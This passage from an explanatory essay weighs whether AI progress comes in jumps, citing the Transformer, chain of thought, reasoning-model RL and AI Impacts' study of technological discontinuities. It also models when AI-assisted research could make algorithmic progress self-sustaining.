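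It is harder to say whether the design changed the trend. Ho and colleagues credit it with a 60-fold gain, which is about four years of progress at their average rate of 2.83-fold a year. The gain came gradually because developers needed years to adopt the design and scale it up.

Compute-optimal training dates from March 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. If Pearce and Song are right about the source of the error, counting parameters properly in small models would have revealed much of the error earlier. But there was little reason to check, because the two rules work about equally well at the sizes tested in 2020 and diverge only in larger models. The 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets is slightly less than one year's growth in compute, which is too little to visibly change a capability trend.

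Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest case of an idea that worked only once models were trained with enough compute. Google researchers described it in January 2022, after others had already trained models to write out intermediate steps. The idea was simple, since teachers have always told pupils to show their working. But Wei and colleagues found that, on maths word problems, it helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. GPT-3, from 2020, was among the first models that large. A researcher who tried it in 2018 would have concluded that it didn't work. METR's time horizons kept doubling roughly every seven months through this period, so prompting alone doesn't seem to have changed that trend.

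The fourth change, RL on problems with checkable answers, became prominent with o1 in September 2024, though again its parts were older. AlphaGo Zero had learned from wins and losses in 2017, and by 2022 researchers were training language models on their own chains of thought, keeping only those that led to right answers. Shen and colleagues' chess models show that the method works even with 20 million parameters if the skill is narrow enough. For general maths, the model must already get some problems right, so early language models would have produced very few answers to reward.

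This change is the one most likely to have sped up an existing trend. METR's time horizons have doubled about every three to four months for models released since 2024, roughly twice as fast as before. But developers also multiplied the compute they used for RL during that time, so the faster growth reflects both the idea and the added compute.

Demski counts two large changes of direction in four years: the training on human feedback behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024. He takes them as evidence that companies can change their methods when the old ones run into limits. But the sample is small. If such changes come at random at a steady rate, two in four years is compatible with an average rate anywhere from one every 16 years to almost two a year.

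### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in a larger sample of 38 trends from the history of technology, including ship size, bridge spans and the power of explosives.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the new record is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It also judged whether each earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump convincing.

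Across the 38 trends, only ten events produced a jump that was both large and convincing. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which released several thousand times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. On average, a trend had about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump per decade, though 12 of the 38 had at least one at some point. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for ordinary trends is probably lower.

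Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, didn't put error rates ten years ahead, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. Chess programs' ratings had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

This base rate favours Christiano's view that jumps are rare, but ten years is a coarse threshold for AI. The Transformer's 60-fold gain wouldn't have counted as a jump even if it had arrived overnight, because four years of normal progress would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a 2007 jump in chess equal to a bit over five years of progress. A jump of that size would matter to a forecaster trying to work out whether an ability will come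 in 2028 or 2033.

The study also leaves out cases where a measure first rises above zero, since any such step would count as an infinitely large jump. That exclusion makes sense for scooters, one of the group's examples, but it would also leave out the first AI proof of an important open conjecture.

A great insight doesn't have to produce a jump. The researchers found none in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived. Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the first non-stop transatlantic flight as an example. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Chain of thought is similar, because models had to reach a certain size before a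 simple idea became useful. Grace notes that one could have predicted the similar jump to intercontinental missiles from how fast rockets were improving.

Someone could still argue that intelligence is special because it depends on one simple algorithm, so finding that algorithm would bring a huge jump. AI Impacts finds this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps have still been rare, but it regards the question as open.

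### Can researchers have ideas faster?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that automating routine work would speed up progress towards AGI, but he doubts it would do much more than double the pace. The ideas he has in mind "aren't things that you can just crank out at 10x the rate" with ten times the spare time. He thinks most people never have one, a lucky person has one in a lifetime, and only an epochal genius has several, after a long struggle with the subject. He also thinks companies like OpenAI aren't working on such ideas, so making their researchers faster wouldn't help much.

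His first point is about individual researchers, but a field can have many of them. Suppose one researcher in a hundred has one such idea in a 40-year career. A field of 100 people would then get one every 40 years on average, while a field of 10,000 would get one about every five months. A larger field doesn't shorten anyone's struggle, but more people struggle at the same time. This reasoning fails if the ideas build on one another, because then no one can have the next idea until someone has had the previous one.

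Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the inputs to AI research, mainly people and compute for experiments, roughly tripled each year, and that efficiency did too. If every idea multiplies efficiency by about the same factor, then ideas came at a steady rate, and each one took about three times as much effort to find as one found a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues' results make even this uncertain, because part of the rise in efficiency may have come from using old ideas at larger scale.

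Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also thinks that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances about constant. He expects advances in AI to come faster, because its research community has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will soon contribute. But he mainly argues that even if language models can't become AGI, the search for a replacement may hardly delay it. Companies have no reason to risk money on a different approach while scaling still works. If it stops working, they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they "already have lying around", and then progress will resume from where it stopped. It took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and a new approach could use today's computers immediately. He therefore thinks even people who expect language models to fail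 should extrapolate from current scaling.

The four changes fit this better than they fit the view that ideas come from nowhere, since each had clear predecessors. But Alexander's own list of landmarks includes a much longer gap. Researchers had networks with several layers by 1967, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010. Companies today would be in a far better position if those 43 years were mainly a wait for compute and data, but they might not be if the field was missing ideas.

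He also assumes that companies can recognise the right proposal. A method whose advantage appears only at large scale will look ordinary in a small test, so companies may have to run many large tests before they find it. Benson-Tilsen would also deny that the right proposal is among those that already exist.

### AI systems as AI researchers

If AI systems can have the ideas, the limits on human researchers matter less. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The loop sustains itself if

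r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The second factor, u, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from existing models and means that tripling a model's effective compute raises its index by about 7 points.

With efficiency and inputs both tripling every year, r is 1, so each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI made little difference to research productivity at the start. By 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9 per cent more productive per point. A gain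 of 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If research inputs triple every year, three of the estimates give the following.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research (r) | Gain needed per index point |
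|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the current 9 per cent would be enough. But if algorithms are now improving tenfold a year, research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So the calculation can't show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

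The speed of progress may not show whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying, either. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-improvement can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification. Improvements that companies share can make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is. METR's finding that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast is therefore compatible with self-amplification or its absence.

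AI could speed up some parts of research but leave others as bottlenecks. If two stages of training each use half the compute, making one of them perfectly efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If progress depends on such experiments, extra AI researchers will soon run short of compute, and the supply of ideas will again depend on it.

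AI systems show signs of getting better at more than routine work, such as deciding what to do next in research, though this is still far short of inventing the Transformer. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues think agents may well become very good at improvements that benchmarks can measure while remaining poor at major breakthroughs. That would leave Benson-Tilsen's kind of idea to people. But they say a system looking only for higher scores might discover a way for models to keep learning efficiently while in use. Lunt and Narayanan both think this ability is what current models lack.
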